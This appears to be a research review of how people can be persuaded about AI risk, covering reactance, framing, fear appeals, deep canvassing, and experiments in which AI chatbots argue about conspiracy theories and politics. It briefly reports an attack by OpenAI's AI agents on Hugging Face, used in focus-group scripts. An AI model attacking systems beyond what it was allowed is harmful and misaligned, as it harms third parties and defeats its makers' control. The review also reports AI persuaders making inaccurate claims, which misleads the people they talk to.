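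Most of these experiments are decades old and small, averaging 95 people across the 17 studies. Their results ranged from −1.57 to +0.32. Wood and Quinn had to infer people's motives because few of the original researchers had measured them. But in a 2026 experiment, announcing the intent to persuade didn't make dialogues with an AI detectably less persuasive.

### Threats to the freedom to decide

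The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* summarises it as the idea that people who find a freedom under threat feel driven to restore it. A teenager whose parents forbid a film may want to see it more. Someone who reads that she must accept a belief can restore her freedom by rejecting it, even if she has no objection to the evidence.

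For a long time nobody had a good way to measure reactance. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen gave people forceful or mild messages about flossing and drinking, and concluded that reactance is best measured as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. Most researchers have since measured it that way.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies published since then. The correlation between forceful language and reactance was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Angrier people were less persuaded (−0.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (−0.18). Stressing what people would gain by following the advice, rather than what they would lose by ignoring it, made no difference.

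Forceful language was weakly correlated with anger (0.21), and anger was weakly correlated with being less persuaded (0.23), so the effect of wording on persuasion through anger should be weaker still. Multiplying the two correlations gives about 0.05, which corresponds to a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. This rough estimate may be too high, because people who already disagreed with a message would have been both angrier and less persuaded whatever its wording.

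Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Words that trigger*, which covered 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that forceful messages typically used expressions such as "must" and "have to", while mild ones used "could" and "consider". Reactance was consistently associated with less persuasion, but the association was fairly weak and results varied widely between studies. Messages with more threatening features didn't provoke a stronger reaction than messages with fewer, so an advocate can't use the number of times he says "must" to predict how much resistance to expect.

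The effect also depends on the listener. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found that highly reactant patients, who tend to resist being told what to do, did 0.79 of a standard deviation better with a less directive therapist. Therapy takes much longer than reading a leaflet and patients usually want to change, so persuasion is unlikely to show an effect that large. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), which reports two experiments with 499 people in total, found that conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by all the pro-environmental appeals, whichever pictures came with them.

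If reactance explained resistance in general, telling people that a message was meant to persuade them should have provoked more resistance than telling them its topic. Wood and Quinn found no such difference, though they caution that the original experiments may not have threatened anyone's freedom enough to test the theory. The two sets of results are compatible if people mind being told "you have to accept this" more than being told "I want to change your mind", which leaves the decision to them.

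### Whether a small number can feel like a trap

The expected-loss argument could feel coercive, even though "there is a 10% chance of catastrophe" isn't a command, because a small concession seems to commit the listener to a large conclusion. Suppose a speaker asks a listener to grant at least a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. She grants it because refusing seems dogmatic. He then multiplies that chance by the size of the loss, and she has apparently agreed that governments should spend enormous sums on prevention. Next time, she may refuse to grant even the 1% in order to avoid that conclusion, regardless of how likely she thinks the catastrophe is.

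Reactance theory offers some support for this account. Jack and Sharon Brehm suggested in 1981 that people react more strongly when a larger proportion of their freedoms is threatened, and an argument that seems to settle how a person should vote, give and work threatens many of them. But few researchers have tested that suggestion, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether expected-value arguments, about AI or anything else, feel coercive.

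Other explanations fit the same behaviour. The listener may have said "1%" to mean "hardly any chance" and withdrawn it when she saw that the speaker took it literally. She may also distrust any argument in which a huge loss makes up for a small probability, as in Pascal's mugging. Not everyone seems to find the argument oppressive. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought a similar argument was good, though they had little need to resist it, since it hadn't raised their estimates.

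To separate some of these explanations, researchers could tell some participants, chosen at random, that advocates will use any answer above 0.1% to argue for an expensive law, and then ask for a probability. If these participants gave lower answers than those who weren't told, and reported more pressure on Dillard and Shen's questions, that would support the coercion account. A third group could read the same text plus a sentence saying that people can accept the number and still oppose the law. If this group gave higher answers than the first, feeling trapped probably lowered the first group's answers. The questions about pressure would be essential because some participants might give a low number to hinder a law they dislike.

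The added sentence would be true, since the number alone doesn't show that the law would work. A speaker who says so gives up no claim he could justify, and if the coercion account is right, he makes it easier for his listener to answer honestly.

### Debating in front of an audience

Someone who sees the speaker as an opponent has another reason not to change her mind, because doing so would mean he had won. She may also assume he has no interest in what she thinks. Collins, Dorison, Gino and Minson (2022) found that people underestimate how willing those who disagree with them are to learn about their views. Correcting this impression made people less hostile and more willing to talk. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind about the subject itself, so we can't tell from this study how much belief change a sense of opposition prevents.

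In a public debate, unlike most private conversations, a speaker may have given up on persuading his opponent and be addressing the onlookers instead. Some people who argue about AI risk online defend the practice on these grounds. They say that opponents hardly ever admit an error in public because it lowers their status, but readers can quietly change their minds and later act as if they had always held the new view. If they are right, a debate in which neither side concedes anything may still have persuaded many people, and an advocate who judges the debate by his opponent's replies will underestimate its effect.

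There is little evidence that an audience makes people stubborn. Wood and Quinn found that in 16 studies where people expected to give their opinions privately on a questionnaire, those opinions shifted towards the speaker's by 0.40 of a standard deviation before the message. In the only two studies where people expected to discuss or defend their opinions, they shifted away from the speaker's by 0.14, which could be chance. Wood and Quinn add that being observed had no significant effect in research on whether people go along with a group's wrong answers or in research on whether they agree with a minority.

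Performing for onlookers can also put them off. A joke at a sceptic's expense may please people who already agree with the speaker, but other sceptics in the audience may feel that it was about them. A debate also tells everyone the topic and both positions in advance, and people who care about the subject prepare their defences when they are warned.

People at the Harvard event who raised their estimates did so in a survey and didn't have to announce the change publicly. An organiser who wants to know whether a debate worked should ask people in writing, before and after, rather than rely on what they say at the microphone.

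### Sounding receptive

Julia Minson, who studies disagreement, and several colleagues looked for ways of arguing that don't make the other person feel like an opponent. They call what they found conversational receptiveness. In Nerenberg's *How to Turn Down the Tension in a Conversation*, Minson defines it as using words that show the other person you are engaging with their view. Being open-minded isn't enough, she says, because other people can't see it.

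Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, trained an algorithm to recognise language that people rate as receptive. It does several things:

- It acknowledges the other view ("I understand that you...").
- It hedges ("perhaps", "sometimes").
- It points out areas of agreement.
- It puts things positively, with fewer words like "no" and "don't".

Writers seemed less receptive when they used explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore", apparently because these words sound like lecturing. IEDP's *Reconcile arguments and move on*, a summary for managers, also recommends keeping claims specific and narrow.

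When government executives discussed contentious policies, their partners saw those whose language the algorithm rated as more receptive as better teammates and advisers. The executives judged their own receptiveness poorly, and their self-ratings didn't predict how their partners saw them. Wikipedia editors whose posts the algorithm rated as more receptive received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Both the executive and Wikipedia results are correlations, and being pleasant may make a person both more receptive and better liked.

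The researchers then taught the features to some writers as a "recipe". Readers who disagreed with these writers were more eager to work with them and rated their messages as more persuasive. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their opinion, as the ratings in AI Impacts' poll suggest.

A follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, comes closer to measuring belief change. It studied online student forums, government executives and, in three experiments, American partisans. People who received receptive messages became more receptive themselves, and their attitudes shifted.

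Francesca Gino is one of the five people who wrote the 2020 paper, and she also worked on the study of underestimated willingness to learn. After problems were found in the data of four other articles she had co-written, many of her co-authors began to report publicly, through a project called Many Co-Authors, where the data in their joint papers came from. The project's entry for the willingness study is *Living #2*. Nobody appears to have published a re-examination of the receptiveness data. Problems in other papers don't show that anything is wrong with these two, but the results of the recipe experiment deserve some caution until someone outside the original team repeats it.

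The advice to hedge and avoid words like "because" is hard to follow in a probability argument about AI. The case for AI risk is a chain of causes, so a speaker explaining why AI might escape human control has to say "because" quite often. Vague hedges can also make people trust a number less. A speaker could instead give a range, and could acknowledge the listener's objection before explaining. Nobody has tested whether combining the two keeps the benefits of each.

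### Listening and deep canvassing

Other researchers have studied high-quality listening, which means paying close attention, showing that one has understood, and not judging. Guy Itzchakov and his colleagues have found that people feel less defensive and describe their own attitudes as less extreme when they talk to someone who listens this way. On this account, people who don't have to defend an opinion can more easily notice its weak points.

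In deep canvassing, a canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks her opinion without criticising it, and invites her to talk about a related experience of her own. He usually tells a story too. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this in Miami with 56 canvassers and 501 voters. Some voters had a conversation of about ten minutes in which they recalled a time when others had judged them for being different, and compared it with what transgender people go through. The rest talked about recycling. The first group's feelings towards transgender people were about 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and the difference lasted at least three months.

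Kalla and Broockman (2020) ran three larger experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers only presented arguments, and voters' attitudes didn't change. Others presented the same arguments but also exchanged stories with voters without judging them. This shifted attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted at least four months. The effect is small, equivalent to about 53% of the voters who exchanged stories holding more favourable attitudes than the average voter who didn't.

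Because those canvassers listened and told stories at the same time, the experiment couldn't show which mattered. In *Listen for a Change?* (2025), Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Roni Porat varied the two separately in video calls about immigration with roughly 1,500 people. A story changed attitudes, and the change was still there five weeks later. High-quality listening made people feel less opposed and think better of the persuader, but it didn't make him more persuasive. This is a serious problem for the idea that people resist persuasion mainly because they feel opposed.

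It is hard to say what these findings imply for AI risk, because researchers have tested these methods mainly on prejudice and on policy questions such as immigration, not on forecasts about technology. No trial published up to October 2026 seems to have tried receptive wording, high-quality listening or deep canvassing on people's estimates of AI risk. A voter who remembers being an outsider has learned something relevant to how she should treat other outsiders, but she has no comparable memory that bears on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Recalling a time when a machine or an employer's software did something nobody intended might make the danger easier to imagine, but she would learn very little from it about whether the probability is 1% or 20%.

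## Which harm a message describes, and in what tone

A speaker who fears that AI could cause human extinction can begin by talking about jobs, children or a recent accident instead, and can sound frightened or hopeful. Researchers call both choices framing.

Equivalence framing means stating the same fact in different words. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and a speaker can say that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe or a 90% chance of not causing one. Both versions contain the same information, so a listener who accepts one and rejects the other is being inconsistent.

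Emphasis framing means choosing which part of a subject to stress. Someone who signs a petition about AI and jobs but ignores one about AI and extinction is consistent, because the petitions are about different harms. Most experiments on AI-risk messages vary the emphasis, so when one message does better than another, people may be responding to how it is written or may think the harm it describes is more likely.

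### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do damage even when they persuade. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The underlying claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms.

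*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested for this effect with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

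Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The third experiment repeated measures from the first two. The existential headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| What people rated | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
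| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 were clearly different from zero. So the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe and, in one study, immediate harm. The only sign of distraction, the −0.42, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in Study 3. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a small effect in Britain is still possible.

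Even people who had just read about existential threats were more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely and AI more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. That may be another case of insensitivity to scale, or people who had already rated the impact of misinformation at 9 may have had no room to rate extinction higher.

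People answering a survey can worry about everything at once, but a legislature or a newspaper has limited time and space. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was similarly cautious, telling the University of Zurich's news service that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

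One argument about institutions is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes this argument premise by premise and suggests a simpler order of events, in which ChatGPT attracted investment, which then made more people worry about existential risk. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

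### Jobs and children against extinction

Even if warnings about extinction don't push out other worries, they may be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about nearer harms instead. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper openly argues for mobilising the public.

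A study in October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

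Some message has to lose a forced choice, even if every message would have moved people, so the test can't show that the existential messages had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi, who did have a control group, found that similar material had one. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was neither good nor bad without it.

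People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Choosing a message as compelling also doesn't mean that someone will write to a legislator.

The test predates the AI incidents of 2026, so extinction may have seemed more speculative to its participants than it would have a year later.

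### Three explanations for the poor result

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail: people avoid thoughts of death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. The researchers admit that they infer these reasons from research on other subjects.

The argument about the avoidance of death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing values and beliefs. In the standard experiment, people write about either their own death or something unpleasant, such as dental pain. After a short delay, they rate an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will rate it more harshly.

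Researchers have struggled to repeat this result. The Many Labs 4 project tried with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories and found little sign of the effect. A re-examination of the project's data, described in Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, found evidence against the effect in most of its analyses. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed attempts, with 101 and 784 people.

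The older evidence also looks weaker on inspection. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 of a standard deviation, but various corrections for unpublished or selectively analysed studies gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic of the theory discusses estimates that an average terror management study had an 8% to 11% chance of finding a significant effect, compared with 5% if there were no effect at all.

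The study closest to AI risk is *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023). In one of its five experiments, some people wrote about their own death, and 47 others wrote about all human life suddenly ending. The second group's answers didn't differ from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing their friends and family. People who wrote about their own death rated the critical essay's author 3.55 out of 7, and everybody else gave 3.56. One follow-up analysis found that people rated the author more harshly after writing about the end of the world than after writing about their own death, but it was one of many and could easily be chance. All five experiments failed to reproduce the standard result.

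Treger and colleagues don't think their results refute the theory, since many published studies support it. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, also found support for a narrower claim. They managed to bring death-related thoughts to mind in a study of 3,447 people across 22 laboratories. But this doesn't show that people with such thoughts reject the message that prompted them.

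The message test also fits badly with the theory that reminders of death put people off. Weapons of mass destruction kill people too, yet messages about them beat those about existential risk. In the focus groups, people who discussed AI and children kept returning to two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. If the theory were right, both themes should have put people off too.

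Exponential growth is hard to grasp. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who extends the first year's increase in a straight line will expect it to be 11 times as large. A person who thinks this way will be surprised by how soon AI becomes powerful, which might explain why a forecast of rapid change seems unrealistic. The message test doesn't support this explanation, though, because nobody in it had to extrapolate anything. The explanation also assumes that AI will keep improving exponentially, which is one of the things sceptics doubt. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration were used to working with numbers but remained unconvinced.

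The lack of a personal reference point is the most plausible of the three. But the self-reference effect that Trippenbach and colleagues cite is mainly a finding that people remember information better if they relate it to themselves. The themes that did best also weren't always closest to people's own lives. Messages about children came second among people without children, and Americans over 65, many of whom have retired, responded especially strongly to messages about jobs.

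People may just think that extinction is unlikely. Someone who gives it a 2% chance and expects AI to take many jobs has a reason to find the message about jobs more compelling, and we don't need a psychological barrier to explain her choice. The polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite suggest that the public considers a catastrophe unlikely.

A warning about something unprecedented can still be easy to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people read stories about harms from AI that featured either an individual victim or statistics. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories with a victim raised it slightly more, apparently because people found them more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI.

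### From a current harm to an actual incident

The research company Engagious tested messages that began with present harms and moved on to catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, it ran focus groups with American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these focus groups.

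The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the August round, details emerged about an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the attack and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

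Engagious now recommends a script in four parts:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, harm to children and loss of privacy
2. The Hugging Face attack
3. Future catastrophes, caused by people using AI or by AI itself
4. Specific rules, such as government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis

This might work because the attack gives the listener an example of AI doing something its makers didn't intend, so she has less to take on trust than when an executive tells her to be afraid. But Engagious gives no scores or participant numbers, and it changed several things between the rounds. It dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, said instead that AI was dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction. Different people may also have attended each round. And because the plan was always to begin with current problems, the groups can't show whether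 that order works better than starting with the incident.

A larger British test gives some idea of how people respond to a warning without an incident. For *UK Compass*, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, most of a year before the Hugging Face attack. People turned a dial between 0 and 100 as they listened to five recorded messages, to show how persuasive they found them, with 50 as neutral. They rated each message again afterwards.

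| Message | After ten seconds | On reflection |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies should pay for creative work they use | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| An independent regulator should be able to switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers should have a say in how AI is used | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control and build safeguards now | 53.9 | Above 67.1 |
| Britain can lead the world in trusted AI | 62.5 | 67.1 |

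The message about long-term risk got the weakest initial reaction, and its average rating briefly dipped just below neutral right after it ended. In the focus groups, one woman called this kind of argument "scaremongering" and another said people could just pull the plug. Yet most groups of listeners rated it considerably higher once they had thought about it. The message about British leadership began with the highest score and ended with the lowest, so a campaigner who looked only at first reactions would drop the wrong message.

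*UK Compass* attributes the fall to hope without accountability. The message about leadership promised benefits but didn't name a responsible party, a concrete harm or a remedy. The three best messages named all three, and the report calls this the strongest predictor of success. Five messages that also differed in subject are too few to establish that. People may just care more about artists' pay than about economic growth. Still, the message about human control was also vague about remedies, so its subject may not be the only reason it scored low.

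### Fear, hope and something to do

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested the effect of emotional tone while keeping the subject the same. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI, or none. All three articles explained that future systems might cause a disaster if someone misused them or if they got out of control. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

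*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* found that the frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk from AI the most. Of those who read it, 9% put the risk at the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called the risk extremely low was a third of the control group's. However, readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect.

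All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, and so were people who thought it would work. The hopeful article may have done well because it gave readers more reason to think that something could be done. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

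Roniger acknowledges that she ran too many tests without firm hypotheses, and she doesn't think the study supports solid recommendations by itself. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

Research on other subjects also suggests that fear can persuade. In a 2015 meta-analysis covering about 27,000 people, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 of a standard deviation more than the comparison messages or conditions. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger.

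Many of those messages were about health, where a person can usually follow the advice alone. A smoker who fears cancer can stop smoking, but someone who fears AI can't make it safe by herself. The most a speaker can honestly offer her is a small part in a collective effort, such as supporting a law. Roniger's results suggest that even this kind of remedy matters, but she didn't test the same frightening article with and without one.

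### A higher estimate or a higher priority

The results of these tests seem to conflict on extinction partly because the tests measured different things. The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger asked how capable, likely or risky something was, and messages about existential risk raised those ratings. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message was most compelling, and people found existential risk less compelling than harms they already cared about.

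Many people worry about AI but give it low priority. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Like other polls, it found that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI when asked about it. But when people ranked problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Raising the 60% to 70% might not move AI up the ranking.

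People also don't need a high p(doom) to support rules on AI. In Engagious's first round, participants backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants those policies could skip the argument about extinction, but that might not work for more demanding measures, such as a pause. In Roniger's experiment, support for a pause responded most to the frightening article. This makes sense, because someone who worries only about chatbots and children has little reason to support stopping all advanced AI development.

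Trippenbach and colleagues hope that action on nearer harms will help with larger ones. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental cause. But they concede that governments could stop at parental controls. A fund to retrain workers would be an even clearer example of a narrow response, since it could satisfy people worried about their jobs and do nothing to prevent extinction.

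### Whether it is honest to lead with another harm

A speaker who mainly fears extinction but talks about jobs may be misleading his listeners about why he wants a law. If they find out, they may decide that he was using them. They could easily find out, because organisations like Seismic publish their strategies.

The usual reply is that people can hold a view for more than one reason. Someone who really does worry about jobs is telling the truth when he says so, and he doesn't have to give all his reasons or put the strongest first. Political movements have long included people who wanted the same law for different reasons.

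That reply is correct but incomplete, because the hidden reason affects what he will settle for. Suppose a woman campaigns for a bypass because she fears that lorries will hit children, but she tells her neighbours only about the noise. The noise is real, and she dislikes it too. If the council then offers everyone double glazing, her neighbours will be delighted, and she will have to either oppose an offer that meets every complaint she made or reveal her fear about the lorries. An advocate who talks only about jobs will be in the same position when a government offers the retraining fund.

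A speaker can avoid this by starting with the nearer harm and then saying that he also fears something worse. Engagious's script does that, and nothing in its focus groups suggests that mentioning catastrophe made the speaker lose his audience once he had a real incident to point to. He doesn't have to give a number, but if a listener asks for his p(doom), he should tell her, even if jobs would be a more popular subject.

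## What conversations with evidence and visible incidents have changed

A talk or a leaflet gives everyone the same argument, but in a conversation a speaker can ask why someone doubts it and answer those doubts. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well this works by having AI chatbots argue with many thousands of people about conspiracy theories and politics. The researchers didn't ask anyone for a p(doom), but their experiments are far larger than any on AI risk, and they show fairly clearly what persuaded people.

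### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model restated the theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which responded to their evidence. A control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

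The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

A 20% reduction in belief takes someone from 80 to 64, still on the believing side of the scale. The psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most people still believed the theory afterwards, and argues that the needs that drew them to it hadn't gone away.

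The study also contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes a notice from *Science*, which published the study. The rules for screening participants differed between the paper and the analysis, and a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still put the reduction at about 20%.

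### Removing one ingredient at a time

A conversation like this could persuade someone because the model is polite, seems neutral, writes at length or knows a lot. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new experiments that took these features away one by one. The 2,193 participants began about 81% sure of their theories.

| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
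|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 10.9 |
| The model informs but doesn't try to persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its replies short | 1 | 13.8 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| The model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
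| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 2 | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker. The model made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation in that version, compared with about 13 in the other versions of that experiment. It used analogies and appeals to emotion instead, such as asking people with theories about 9/11 to think of the victims and first responders. Some of the 3.8-point fall in belief may not be due to persuasion, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

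The other versions may have differed more than the table shows. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Announcing the intention to persuade may have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points, or not at all. So the result doesn't rule out a moderate version of the older finding that people are harder to persuade when they are warned of the attempt.

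The results suggest that people with strong loyalties can respond to evidence. Among people who said nearly everyone close to them shared their theory, the standard conversation reduced belief by 7 points more than the unrelated one did. It also reduced belief among people who had little trust in AI. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began on the believing side of the scale ended on the disbelieving side, compared with 1.5% of the control group. But most believers did not switch sides, and people who had found earlier counterarguments weak moved less than others.

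Every version Costello and colleagues tested responded to the person's own theory, so nobody knows how a page of general facts would have done. They think people could be about as persuasive as the model if they had comparable evidence to hand, but a person would need to know a great deal about whatever theory came up.

### Facts in political arguments, accurate or not

Giving facts was also the most persuasive strategy on political questions, which often have no right answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. They randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies in each conversation.

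Models instructed to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which has worked for human canvassers, did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. So did moral reframing, or arguing from values the listener already holds. Giving the model information about the person in advance, including her explanation of her view, added less than half a percentage point on average. A model without that information could still respond to whatever she wrote during the conversation, so the small gain doesn't show that a person's reasons don't matter.

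Instructing the models to use facts made them more persuasive but less accurate. Under those instructions, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments, the figures were 56% and 70%. The inaccurate claims don't seem to explain the extra persuasion, because instructing one model to make things up produced more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. They were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

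Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models shifted opinions on policy questions by about 14 points in written conversations, more than any of the human groups they were compared with. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research.

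The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7, though the improvement could be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

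Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under these limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because by the paper's figures the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation and tied with an AI that made 12.

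People were also about as likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when the claims were accurate as when they were inaccurate. A listener persuaded by a large number of factual claims may therefore have learned something true, or may just have been swayed by how many there were.

How long the effects last seems to depend on the subject. The fall in conspiracy beliefs persisted for two months with little change. On political issues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the 2025 study. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a political issue, while few keep hearing new arguments about the moon landing. If so, changes in views about AI risk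 would probably fade too, since people often argue about it in the news.

### Answering a reason and announcing a number

Addressing people's reasons for disagreeing seems to have mattered most in these conversations, and a probability argument doesn't do that by giving them a number.

Imagine a woman who thinks that people would almost certainly notice a dangerous AI and switch it off in time. She puts the chance that they would fail at 10%, and the chance that their failure would end in catastrophe at 20%, so her overall estimate is 2%. A speaker tells her that his own estimate is 10%. He hasn't mentioned the off switch, so all she can do is decide how far to trust him. If he asks why her estimate is so low, he can offer evidence about whether people would notice in time. If that raises her 10% to 30%, her overall estimate rises to 6%, and she has a reason for it that doesn't depend on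 her opinion of him. (Or he may find that her evidence is better than his, in which case he should lower his own estimate.)

He still has a harder task than someone arguing against a conspiracy theory. A person who thinks NASA faked the moon landing may point out that the flag seems to wave where there is no wind. A horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out, and anyone can look this up. No such fact settles whether people in 2060 will switch off an AI in time. Facts about today's AI systems are available, but in the podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed, optimists and pessimists mostly agreed on those facts and disagreed about what would follow from them.

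Even an equally strong argument for AI risk would look much weaker in a survey that measures percentage points. If the averages in the second conspiracy experiment were one person's credence, the fall from 80.5% to 65.9% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 2. Equally strong evidence for AI risk would raise the woman's credence only from 2% to about 4%.

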